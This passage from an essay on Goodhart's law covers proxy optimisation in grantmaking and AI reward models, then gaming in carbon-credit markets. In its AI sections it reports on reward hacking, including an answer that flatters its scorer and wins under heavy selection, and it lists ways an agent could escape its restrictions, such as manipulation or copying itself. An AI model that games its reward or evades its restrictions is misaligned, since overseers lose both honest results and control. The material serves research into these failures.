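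Comparing same-day forecasts of the risk with and without the project removes that penalty, because the discovery affects both. But it also tempts grantees to exaggerate the risk without the project. If the panel expects a 9% risk with the project, a grantee who persuades it that the risk without the project is 12% instead of 10% triples the apparent benefit.

Karger and colleagues reward persuasion only when it improves accuracy. Suppose an argument moves a forecaster from 20% to 50%. If the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.25 and whoever made the argument gains 0.39. If it doesn't, the error rises from 0.04 to 0.25 and they lose 0.21. This is a good rule for near-term events, but for extinction there is no outcome to put into the formula. Using another team's opinion in place of the outcome would reward an argument that misled both teams.

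The closest test so far is the 2022 tournament, which rewarded persuasive argument as well as accuracy, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. After months of debate, the views of experts and superforecasters on AI had barely converged. That suggests a panel is hard to persuade, though it may be equally slow to respond to sound evidence. Nobody in the tournament stood to win a large grant by pushing the forecast one way, so it provides little evidence about the effect of determined lobbying.

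Grantees can also game the proxy questions instead of trying to influence the forecasters. If a panel treats a new government department for AI alignment as a sign of safety, a government that wants credit can set one up with no budget. Under a fixed index, the department would still earn points. Forecasters can notice that it has no budget and stop lowering their estimate of the risk, provided that their pay doesn't depend on agreeing with colleagues who haven't noticed.

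## Does optimising a proxy waste effort or do harm?

The four views differ first over whether pushing hard on a proxy more typically wastes effort or does harm. An alignment department with no budget wastes a funder's money but leaves the risk unchanged, while a laboratory that hides accidents to protect its inspection record makes the risk worse. As optimisation pressure rises, results on the true goal can keep improving, stop improving or get worse. Anyone who thinks they usually get worse has good reason to reject fixed indices altogether. If they mostly just stop improving, a flawed index may cost money but is otherwise fairly safe to try.

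### When harder selection still helps

Suppose a funder scores projects, and each score is the project's true value plus an error. Value and error are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). This is the regressional case. Projects that score 4 are worth 2 on average, while a project picked at random is worth 0 on average, so the score is still well worth using.

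Selecting from more projects also keeps raising the expected value of the top scorer. The top scorer out of 100 projects is worth about 1.8 on average, and the top scorer out of 10,000 about 2.7. A funder who could see true value would average 2.5 and 3.9. The noise removes 29% of the gain in both cases but never reverses it.

All this depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A heavy-tailed error is usually small but occasionally enormous, as when someone misplaces a decimal point. The table compares normally distributed errors with heavier-tailed errors that have the same mean and variance (a rescaled Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom).

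| Score | Average value with normal errors | Average value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

For projects that score below 3, heavy-tailed errors are better because most of them are tiny. Above 3 they are worse, and a project that scores 20 is almost certainly an ordinary one with a huge error. Fewer than one project in fifty scores above 3 with either kind of error, so a funder who checked a few dozen ordinary projects would see nothing wrong with the heavy-tailed proxy and might even prefer it.

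### Weak, strong and benign cases

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work out how general this pattern is. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and ask how well M and G correlate among the top scorers. They call the effect weak if that correlation is near zero and strong if it is negative. They assume that G and ξ are independent in all but one of their theorems.

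When the goal and the proxy's error are both normally distributed, stronger selection on the proxy shrinks its correlation with the goal towards zero, but extremely slowly, and the goal keeps rising. If the goal is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the goal rises and then levels off. If the errors follow a power law, which has a much heavier tail, the goal rises and then falls back to 0.5, the average across all options.

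If the goal and the error both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. If the goal does, M becomes an excellent guide to it among the very highest scores. If the error does, the correlation between M and the goal eventually turns negative, but this can require extreme selection. In one of the paper's examples, it happens only when the selector keeps about one option in four million.

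Independence also limits the damage. A project with a higher true value is at least as likely to pass a threshold as one with a lower value, since their errors come from the same distribution. The average value of the projects that pass is therefore at least the average value of all projects. Selecting too strictly can waste a funder's effort by giving worse results than moderate selection, but it does no harm, because on average the results are no worse than picking at random.

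Optimising a proxy does harm only if the proxy's errors depend on the true value. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example in which an AI system produces three kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | How often it occurs | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad but flattering to the scorer | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

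The score looks useful because it ranks nearly all answers correctly. If the system writes one answer, its average acceptability is 0.74. If it writes four and keeps the top scorer, the average rises to 0.84. With 20 answers the average falls back to 0.73, and with 100 it drops to 0.47, far worse than with no selection. Someone who inspected 20 random answers would have a 67% chance of seeing none of the bad kind.

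Only one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems drops the assumption that the proxy's error is independent of the goal, and it describes a much worse case. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is lowest. As selection on the proxy gets stricter, the average value of the goal among the selected options falls without limit.

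Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption throughout. They also change the definitions so that they depend mainly on the value G ends up with. In the benign case, M and G stop correlating among top scorers, but G still approaches its maximum. In the weak case, G stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. The same situation can therefore have a different label in each paper.

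| Goal and error | What happens to the goal | Label in El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Label in Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Bounded goal, exponential error, independent | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded goal, power-law error, independent | Rises, then returns to the average | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential goal, heavy-tailed error that is largest when the goal is small | Falls to its minimum | Not covered | Strong |

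For normal variables, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dependence matters less than one might fear. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance (how far they move together). The average goal among options that score above a high threshold m is then approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is half of m, as in the first example. It becomes negative only if c is below −a, which means M and G were negatively correlated before anyone selected on M, so the proxy had poor validity from the start. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule out this case by assuming that the goal varies more than the error.

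The results are much worse in their heavy-tailed case. The goal averages 1 with no selection. Among options that score above 100, it averages about 0.0001 with one choice of settings and about 0.000001 with a somewhat lighter tail. A lighter tail lowers the average here because a large error then requires an even smaller goal. The harm therefore depends on which options have the large errors as well as on the weight of the tail, and a designer has to know both.

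Even light-tailed errors in a proxy can limit the gains from selecting on it. In an example adapted from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), true value is normally distributed, and only projects worth between −1 and 1 are scored with any error. Almost all very high scores then belong to these middling projects, so stricter selection never finds the best projects.

### Experiments with reward models

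We can't tell from theory which of these cases is common. The best experimental evidence comes from AI, where developers train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, then train a chatbot to score highly on it. Experimenters usually can't ask people to judge millions of answers, so they treat a large "gold" reward model as the true goal and train smaller proxy models to imitate it.

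Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton established this design in 2023. They measured how far optimisation had moved the chatbot's behaviour from its starting point, a distance K. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) recounts that the gold reward at first rose roughly with the square root of K and then fell. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this happened both when they trained the chatbot and when they used best-of-n sampling, in which the system writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

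Jacek Karwowski and colleagues later offered a geometric explanation, which Aouad and colleagues also summarise. The behaviours available to an agent form a many-sided solid, and training moves the agent through it in a direction that raises the proxy. While the agent is in the interior, this can also raise the true reward. Once the agent reaches a face, it can only slide along that face, and on some faces raising the proxy lowers the true reward. Neth's agent did the same when it ran out of spare resources and began giving up beauty for happiness. The explanation suggests early stopping, halting training before the agent slides too far.

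Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested for harm more directly. They count a proxy as hacked only if optimising it yields less true reward than a base policy, the ordinary behaviour the designer had in mind when choosing the proxy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. A system trained to raise it made its cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the drivers behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

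They ran five such tests. The table shows the median true reward over five runs (higher is better). "Restrained" training penalises behaviour that departs from the base policy.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Best restrained training | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
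| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes in a toy world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone did harm in all five tasks, and restrained training on the same proxy beat the base policy in all five. This is strong evidence that how hard a proxy is optimised matters as much as which proxy is chosen. The results don't show much about how often proxies do harm, because at least three of the simulations were already known examples of the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the best of several strengths of restraint, which they could identify only by measuring the true reward. They didn't train the chatbot on the gold model because, with enough pressure, the chatbot could exploit that model too.

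Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, made a proxy that was exactly right except for the top 5% of 60,000 answers, which it ranked in reverse order. The true reward still rose and then collapsed as the number of sampled answers grew. From about 50 sampled answers upwards, a well-chosen strength of selection gave a true reward about 10% higher than always taking the top scorer. They also trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs the true reward again peaked and fell.

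Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible curves: steady gain, gain then loss, loss then gain, and loss from the start. They present a theorem that the curve never changes direction more than once, but this can't be true for every proxy. Suppose an answer is good only if its score is above the median and not between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles. The top scorer among 7 answers is then good 92% of the time, among 500 only 6% of the time, and among 100,000 almost always. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar curve with two turns in a numerical example. A funder who sees results fall therefore can't be sure that they won't later rise above their earlier peak.

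The gold model in these experiments is itself only a proxy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) avoids this problem by using school mathematics problems, which have right answers. Accuracy still rose and then fell as the system chose from more candidates, so the effect isn't just a quirk of gold models. With a more cautious selection rule, which doesn't trust the score on unfamiliar answers, accuracy kept rising.

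*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overstates every answer by the same amount still ranks answers perfectly, so optimising it is harmless. The paper also describes a case in which optimisation only wasted effort. A prompt change that copied the expected wording raised an AI system's score for the quality of its reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%, but did not improve its precision at identifying defects.

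### Knowing when to stop

If moderate optimisation of a proxy helps and heavy optimisation does harm, the obvious remedy is to stop in between. Marklund and colleagues, who proved that gentle optimisation of a crude proxy can improve on the starting point, recommend such limits. Finding the right place to stop is hard, and each method that researchers have proposed needs some information about the true goal.

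Khalaf and colleagues find the peak by scoring a sample of answers with both the proxy and the true reward. This can be practical in AI because a developer can use a slow, expensive judge once to decide how far to trust a cheap one.

Laidlaw and colleagues need less information. They prove that the improvement in true reward is at least

(P − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

Here P is the improvement in the proxy, r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and D measures how far the new behaviour departs from the old. Improvements in the proxy and the true reward are both measured in standard deviations. Suppose r is 0.9. If the proxy improves by 1.5 and D is 4, the true reward must have improved by at least 0.7. If the proxy improves by 3 but D is 100, the lower bound is −1.5, so the true reward may have got worse. An agent can therefore stop optimising while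 the true reward is still guaranteed to have improved, but only if someone has already estimated r.

But staying close to familiar behaviour isn't always enough. Kwa and colleagues study K, the distance measure that developers usually use and the one used in Gao's experiments. They prove that if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, a system can reach an arbitrarily high average score while K stays close to zero, by very occasionally producing an extreme answer. Its true performance may then be no better than before. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer their measure, D, partly because it penalises rare, unfamiliar behaviour much more heavily.

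Aouad and colleagues ask how the stopping point should move as evidence about the true goal accumulates. Their gold model, with 70 billion parameters, compared up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these comparisons, then let each proxy choose among as many as 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. In their theory, the largest possible gain is

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

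M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, and σ measures how much true quality varies. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling and risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward closely followed the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit), though a plain logarithm did almost as well (0.990). More evidence therefore makes optimising the proxy safer, but only slowly. In the theory, doubling the best possible gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

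If M is zero, the formula gives a maximum gain of zero. This is too pessimistic for existential risk. Nobody has ever compared two projects by how much they really reduced that risk, so the formula, taken literally, would make every index of it useless. But the theory, like the main theorem of Marklund and colleagues, doesn't allow for using what we know about one option to judge another. It does show that how far we can safely optimise depends on what we know about the true goal, and an index can't create that knowledge.

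Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI should accept a limit on optimisation. They add that the strong case is plausibly the default, since the better outcomes need special conditions. The first claim seems right for any goal that people can't sample. The second is weaker, because a lack of proof that an error is harmless doesn't make harm likely. In the independent cases, even heavy-tailed errors may only waste effort.

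### Could the effect reach extinction?

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider the most extreme version of the claim, "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", which holds that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity". They ask what a model would need to test the usual argument for this law, and take no position on whether the law is true.

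That argument has four steps. People can't specify their values perfectly. An agent with a flawed goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources. Enough of this would kill everyone, since people depend on those surroundings. And restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful agent. A model can test the argument only if it represents each step:

- Ideas such as "human" and "harm" can't be basic building blocks of the model. If the agent simply has one button marked "help" and another marked "harm", the model assumes away the difficulty of specifying values.
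- The agent must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must stand for human extinction. Crashing a boat in a racing game doesn't count.
- The agent must have at least one way round its restrictions, such as manipulating other agents, copying itself, tampering with restrictions that are part of its world, or using effects its designer didn't know about.

The modeller must also have genuinely tried to make the model reflect the world. For a rigorous proof, experts must be able to work out the agent's near-optimal strategies. Some variants of poker meet only this last condition. The real world meets all the others, but it is too complex for experts to work out those strategies.

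The experiments described above fall well short of this list. A traffic simulator doesn't represent human extinction, and a chatbot that picks among 8,192 answers can't dismantle the computer it runs on. The experiments show that optimisation can turn a useful proxy into a harmful one, but not how much harm could result. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any adequate model would be too complex to analyse, and that the direct experiment, building ever more powerful AI, could cause the disaster it was meant to test for. If so, the risk might be "invisible to current scientific methods", whether or not it is real.

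Their law also concerns unlimited optimisation, and they don't estimate how much optimisation would be dangerous. The law is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a foundation paid grants according to an index, but it gives more reason for caution about giving a very capable AI system the same index to optimise.

### What would settle the question for a given index

The designer of an index would need to know whether its largest errors are bigger than the largest real differences between projects, and whether those errors favour harmful projects. The designer would learn little about either from a pilot under moderate pressure. Normal and heavy-tailed errors begin to give different results at scores above 3 in the first table, and only about three projects in a pilot of 200 would score that high.

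Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings that a chatbot wrote, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for text with unusually high scores and found nothing extreme. They still couldn't rule out a heavy tail, because there were more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Light-tailed scores also don't show that the errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence is probably why Gao's chatbots got worse.

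Before attaching money to an index, a funder could pay people to design projects that would score as high as possible, then ask experts whether those projects would reduce the risk. This would expose some harmful projects that score well and that a pilot would miss. It wouldn't catch harmful projects that nobody thought of or that the experts misjudged.

Capping each score would remove the heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can backfire when true value is also heavy-tailed. A trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. Capping could cause the same problem in existential-risk reduction if a few projects do most of the good. When one project scores ten times as high as the rest, the funder can't tell from the score whether it is the best project in the portfolio or the largest error in the index.

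## Can rules keep a measure honest? Evidence from carbon markets

Carbon markets have tried to separate real effects from errors for about 25 years. They pay for emissions that did not happen, which nobody can see, and they have used detailed formulas, outside auditors, reserves against error and United Nations supervision to keep the count accurate. Researchers can check many of the results afterwards, at least roughly. This makes carbon markets unusually good evidence on whether rules can protect a measure once money depends on it. The markets are also large, with more than 5.9 billion credits since 2005 according to *Project-Based Carbon Credit Markets* (Broekhoff, Conley and Patnaik, 2026).

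### How a credit is calculated

Carbon credits also cover other gases, in amounts that would warm the planet as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Benedict Probst and colleagues give the basic formula in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*:

credits = baseline − (project emissions + leakage)

The baseline is the emissions that would have occurred without the payment. Project emissions are what the site still emits. Leakage is the emissions the project shifts elsewhere, as when loggers who lose access to one forest cut down another. A project that would have gone ahead without the payment is called non-additional. Its true baseline equals its own emissions, so it deserves no credits. The saving also has to last, a requirement known as permanence.

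A developer can measure project emissions with a meter or a satellite, but the baseline is always an estimate. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2008 that it is "impossible to know with certainty" whether a project is additional, as Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi note in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (2025).

Suppose a factory would have emitted 100 tonnes and, with cleaner equipment, emits 80. There is no leakage, so it has saved 20 tonnes. But its owner claims a baseline of 160 and receives 80 credits. A company buys them and emits 80 tonnes that it would otherwise have had to cut.

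| | Factory's emissions | Buyer's extra emissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| True baseline, 20 credits | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Inflated baseline, 80 credits | 80 | 80 | 160 |

With the true baseline, the trade leaves total emissions unchanged. With the inflated one, it adds 60 tonnes.

Owners have a strong incentive to exaggerate the baseline, because a tonne added to it on paper earns as much as a tonne actually cut. If cutting a tonne costs $15 and a credit sells for $10, an honest owner would have to spend $300 to cut 20 tonnes and earn $200, so wouldn't do it. The owner with the inflated baseline spends the same $300 and earns $800. Even an honest mistake of 10%, a baseline of 110 instead of 100, yields 30 credits for 20 real tonnes, which is 50% too many.

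### Making waste in order to destroy it

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that a tonne of HFC-23 warms the planet about as much as 12,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that destroying it costs less than the resulting carbon credits are worth. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories could therefore profit by producing more of the gas and destroying it.

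In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) studied factories in the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which let rich countries meet part of their Kyoto targets by buying credits from poorer ones. The factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. Even the amount of refrigerant they made seemed to depend mainly on the CDM's rules.

Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss later found the same behaviour in Russia, under a sister scheme called Joint Implementation. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* describes a plant in Perm that made sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), a gas used in electrical equipment, and produced some of it as waste. The plant's waste SF6 rose from 2% of its useful output before it could earn credits to 16.9% between 2008 and 2010. If 2% was the normal rate,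 the plant would not otherwise have made 88% of the waste gas that earned it credits. Schneider estimates that the Russian plants received 28 million to 33 million excess credits.

The plants could do this without falsifying any readings. They made the gas and then destroyed it, so an auditor who checked only the incinerator would have found nothing wrong.

But the extra waste showed up in the plants' own records, and buyers could respond once researchers exposed it. The European Union, a major buyer, stopped accepting industrial gas credits in 2013. The CDM's board also rewrote its rule, though Probst and colleagues report that most plants never used the new version because demand for their credits had disappeared.

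### Paying for what would have happened anyway

Wind farms that would have been built without carbon credits are harder to spot. To qualify for CDM credits, a renewable energy project had to show that its expected rate of return was below a benchmark without the credits and above it with them. Developers supplied the forecasts, and officials couldn't verify them.

Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, tested the results without seeing anyone's accounts. They used data on 1,346 Indian wind farms, 476 of them registered for credits, and compared farms built in the same state and year. If a farm with credits was larger, in a windier place and closer to the grid than one built without them, it was the better investment. Since the worse farm was built without help, the better one very likely would have been too.

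In 2011, for example, a 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi in Gujarat received credits. Ten miles away, another developer finished a 7.5-megawatt farm without credits, on a site that offered about 5% less power per megawatt of capacity and was three miles further from a substation.

By this test, 257 of the 476 farms, which held 52% of the credits, plainly did not need the subsidy. The true number is probably higher, since a farm can be profitable without beating a neighbour on all three counts. For the programme's credits to save one tonne each on average, each credit that went to the other farms would have had to save 2.12 tonnes.

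Calel and colleagues calculate that a lottery would have sent fewer credits to wind farms that plainly didn't need them. They suggest this was partly because Indian officials wanted the projects that would contribute most to development, which were often large farms on good sites and therefore the most likely to make money without credits.

Better monitoring would not have solved this, because only the firm knows what it would have done without the money from carbon credits. Romm and colleagues describe a study of Chinese manufacturers in the CDM, which concluded that projects that need no help can still enter the program when emissions monitoring is "essentially perfect".

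To keep developers from setting their own baselines, California's forest programme often uses the average amount of carbon per hectare for that type of forest in the region. If half the forests hold 140 tonnes per hectare and half hold 60, the baseline is 100, which is right on average. But joining is voluntary. Owners whose forests hold 140 tonnes can claim 40 credits a hectare without changing anything, while owners whose forests hold 60 have little reason to join, so the baseline is biased low for the forests that enrol.

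Selection like this seems to have happened. Badgley and colleagues, who studied 72 projects, blamed it for California's excess credits. Probst and colleagues describe two other studies, one of 90 projects across the United States and one of 16 in California. Neither found that the projects had a significant overall effect on the forests. Owners who joined had already been logging less than average for decades.

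### The dispute over tropical forests

Developers who protect tropical forests have usually written their own baselines. Many extrapolate from past deforestation and keep the baseline fixed for ten years. West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, compared these baselines with later deforestation in similar unprotected areas. For each project they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of areas that together had lost forest at about the same rate as the project site before the project began.

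West and colleagues studied 26 sites in six countries and found evidence of less deforestation than in the controls at only six. Developers of the 18 projects with enough published data to count credits had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimate that about 5.5 million of these, or 6%, represented real reductions. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their own emissions.

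West and colleagues can't say how much of this was gaming. Some developers may have inflated their baselines to sell more credits. Others may have relied on alarming trends that did not continue, and the ten-year rule discouraged them from correcting their baselines. So even when satellites record the outcome, it is hard to tell whether a proxy was never valid or became invalid because people gamed it.

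Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, reject the study and call for its retraction or heavy revision. (One of them sits on an advisory group at Verra, the registry that certified the projects.) They point out that the satellite data miss some clearing and also mark some standing forest as cleared. If these errors are equally common at the project and its controls, the share of the real difference that the method finds is

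share of real clearing detected − share of standing forest wrongly marked as cleared

With error rates from wet tropical forests, a project that stopped all deforestation would appear to have stopped about 83% of it (0.83 − 0.002). With error rates from a study of drier African forests, it would appear to have stopped only 11% (0.19 − 0.08).

They also object to the controls. Three of the four areas matched with a rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of Congo were mostly savanna. When they removed one filter from the matching procedure, the results for seven sites reversed. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

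These are serious criticisms of the estimates for individual projects, but they are a much weaker defence of the market as a whole. Mitchard and colleagues also found two calculation errors, but correcting them raises the share of real credits only from 6.1% to 9.8%. Allowing for satellite errors at the wet-forest rate would raise it to about 12%. The dry-forest rate would change the share far more, but applies to only some of the projects.

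Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues compared individual pixels of satellite imagery instead of whole project areas. For 26 projects that both they and West's team studied, Probst and colleagues calculate that 18.5% of the credits were real using Guizar-Coutiño's figures and 10.5% using West's. Most credits were therefore empty by either method. But the correlation between the two teams' results for individual projects was only 0.4. Researchers can be fairly confident that the market issued far too many credits, but much less confident about which projects received them. A rule that paid each project by its measured result would depend on these less certain project-level results.

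### Small exaggerations that multiply

Many poor households cook over open fires, and a more efficient stove can save wood. The number of carbon credits a stove project earns depends on how often people use the new stove, how much wood it saves and how much of that wood would not have grown back. These factors are multiplied together, so a developer who overstates each one by a factor of two gets eight times as many credits as it should. According to Probst and colleagues, Gill-Wiehl and colleagues recalculated the savings of 51 projects and found that the projects had probably achieved 10.9% of what they claimed.

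Surveys are part of the problem, because households may tell a developer what they think it wants to hear. In a randomised trial of one CDM-approved stove in India, 40% of the households that received it also kept using their old stove. The new stoves did not significantly reduce firewood use.

Developers and regulators also choose how much to deduct for leakage, the emissions that shift elsewhere when a project reduces logging. California deducts 20%, though Romm and colleagues cite published estimates of 80% or more for reduced logging in the United States. If a project protects 100 tonnes of carbon and loggers release 80 tonnes elsewhere, it has saved 20 tonnes but receives 80 credits. A study cited by Brookings found that only about a quarter of projects made any deduction for leakage.

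Developers also assess the risk that their own forests will burn or be logged, which determines how many credits they must set aside. Probst and colleagues describe a recalculation of 57 forestry projects, which found that developers had received on average 26.5% more credits than sound risk management would allow. The monitoring period also varies by programme, from five years to a hundred.

### About one credit in six

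Probst and colleagues pooled 14 studies of 2,346 projects that account for about a fifth of all carbon credits. They estimate that 812 million of the 972 million credits examined probably did not represent real emissions reductions.

| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | 0% | Developers would have built the farms anyway |
| Forest management in the United States | 0% | Owners who already logged little joined |
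| Cookstoves | 11% | Favourable assumptions about use and fuel |
| SF6 destruction | 16% | Plants made extra waste |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Baselines were too high |
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% | Plants made extra waste |

The two zeros partly reflect a convention, because Probst and colleagues counted a finding of no statistically significant effect as no effect. This may make the pooled estimate too low. But the estimate may also be too high, because most of the studies didn't account for leakage, and the pooling leaves out permanence and double counting. The review also shares several authors with the studies it pools, so it isn't a fully independent check on them. Correcting for these problems seems unlikely to raise the estimate from one in six to more than half.

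HFC-23 destruction did best, even though it was the most notorious case of gaming. Hardly anyone destroys the gas unless a government orders it or somebody pays, so much of what these projects did was additional, although some plants made extra waste. The 68% figure rests on only a handful of plants. Wind farms produced real electricity without gaming the rules, yet their credits delivered far less climate benefit, so a designer who looks only for cheating would miss the larger loss.

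### Who pays the auditor

Most programmes require an outside audit, but the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose a client by being strict.

Romm and colleagues cite figures from Joint Implementation, where the side that wanted the credits also picked the auditors. One firm, Bureau Veritas Certification, audited the projects behind 78% of the scheme's credits, and its market share grew over time. In a random sample of projects it approved, 77% had made implausible claims to be additional. The figure for other auditors was 12%, though another 46% of their projects made questionable claims. This is what one would expect if developers preferred lenient auditors, but it doesn't prove that they did, because Bureau Veritas may also have worked mainly in the countries with the worst projects.

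Neither the registry nor the buyer has much reason to object to overcrediting. The registry collects its fee, and the buyer gets a cheap credit that counts for as much as a good one. Among the 20 companies that used the most credits from the largest registries between 2020 and 2023, 87% of the credits came from project types with a high risk of overcrediting. The buyer also learns nothing more about a credit's quality by using it, unlike a builder, who may discover that steel is weak when it bends.

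### Have the corrections worked?

Registries have begun to set baselines themselves instead of leaving this to developers. In November 2023 Verra published a method under which it manages how forest baselines are set, according to Third World Network's *Study suggests that carbon offset projects not as beneficial as claimed* (2024). Developers can no longer pick a comparison area that suits them, but Verra still has its own conflict of interest.

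Some reformers would go further and use dynamic baselines, which analysts recalculate from control areas while the project runs. West and colleagues think these would help by capturing changes in crop prices or government policy that affect both the project and control areas. The researchers also warn that a developer could deliberately damage the control areas to make the project look better, and that a long project may outlast any suitable controls.

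Buffer pools, the shared reserves of credits that cover later losses, still look too small. Brookings cites research that reached this conclusion for several programmes. Cabiyo and Field propose also holding back credits to cover accounting errors, which would require even larger reserves.

Registries have also excluded some of the weakest project types. In 2019, Verra and Gold Standard, the two largest certifiers of voluntary credits, stopped accepting new grid-connected renewable projects in most countries. Annual credits from renewable energy have fallen by more than 70 million since 2021, partly because wind and solar projects are now viable without revenue from credits. But a newer body, the Global Carbon Council, still accepts them. Meanwhile, credits from household projects, mostly cookstoves and energy efficiency, have quadrupled. Unless the new stove projects are much better than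 the ones Gill-Wiehl and colleagues examined, the market has replaced one doubtful type of credit with another.

Quality labels have changed what buyers want. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market published principles in 2023 and now labels the crediting methods that meet them. Programmes have revised some of their methods in response, and labelled credits sell for more. Broekhoff and colleagues see this as a sign of progress. (Broekhoff advises the council through his employer.) But their evidence concerns prices and purchases, and a higher price doesn't show that a labelled credit represents a full tonne.

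A label also applies to a method rather than to individual projects, and projects that use the same method can differ greatly. Private agencies rate individual projects but often don't publish the ratings. According to Brookings, prices have tracked ratings more closely in the past two years, yet the lowest-rated credits can still cost more than the highest-rated ones.

The Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism, the successor to the CDM, has stricter rules. They lower each baseline to allow for overestimation and require continuous monitoring of the risk that stored carbon will escape. Negotiators finished the rulebook in late 2024 and the mechanism issued its first credits in early 2026, so there has been little time to find out whether those credits are sound. Romm and colleagues think the 2024 negotiations left the quality problem largely unsolved.

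As of late 2026, the reforms have changed rules and prices, but it is still unclear how much they have raised the share of credits that are real.

### Trading without a hypothetical baseline

Capped trading avoids much of this trouble. A government caps the total emissions of a group of firms and issues one allowance for each tonne under the cap. Each firm must hand over an allowance for every tonne it emits, and firms can trade allowances. If two firms emit 60 tonnes each and the cap is 100, they must cut 20 tonnes between them. The firm that can cut more cheaply will cut more and sell its spare allowances to the other.

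The regulator has to measure what the firms emit but not estimate what they would have emitted otherwise. A firm can still cheat by underreporting, but an inspector with a meter can catch it.

Broekhoff and colleagues cite substantial research showing that well-designed carbon pricing and regulation can cut emissions without undermining economic growth. They also describe a 1980s American scheme that let fuel producers trade credits for taking lead out of petrol. The scheme measured lead content against a legal limit, so it too avoided a hypothetical baseline. Lead levels fell faster than projected, and the reduction cost about 20% less than it would have under alternatives without trading. Researchers still need a counterfactual to estimate what such schemes achieve, but no firm's income depends on that estimate.

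Caps also have problems. The Kyoto Protocol set Russia's and Ukraine's targets relative to their emissions in 1990, just before the Soviet collapse shrank their industries, so the limits required almost no cuts. A cap can also push production to places it doesn't cover. Caps work much better for power stations than for farms or kitchens, whose emissions are small, scattered and expensive to measure. This is one reason governments turned to offsets.

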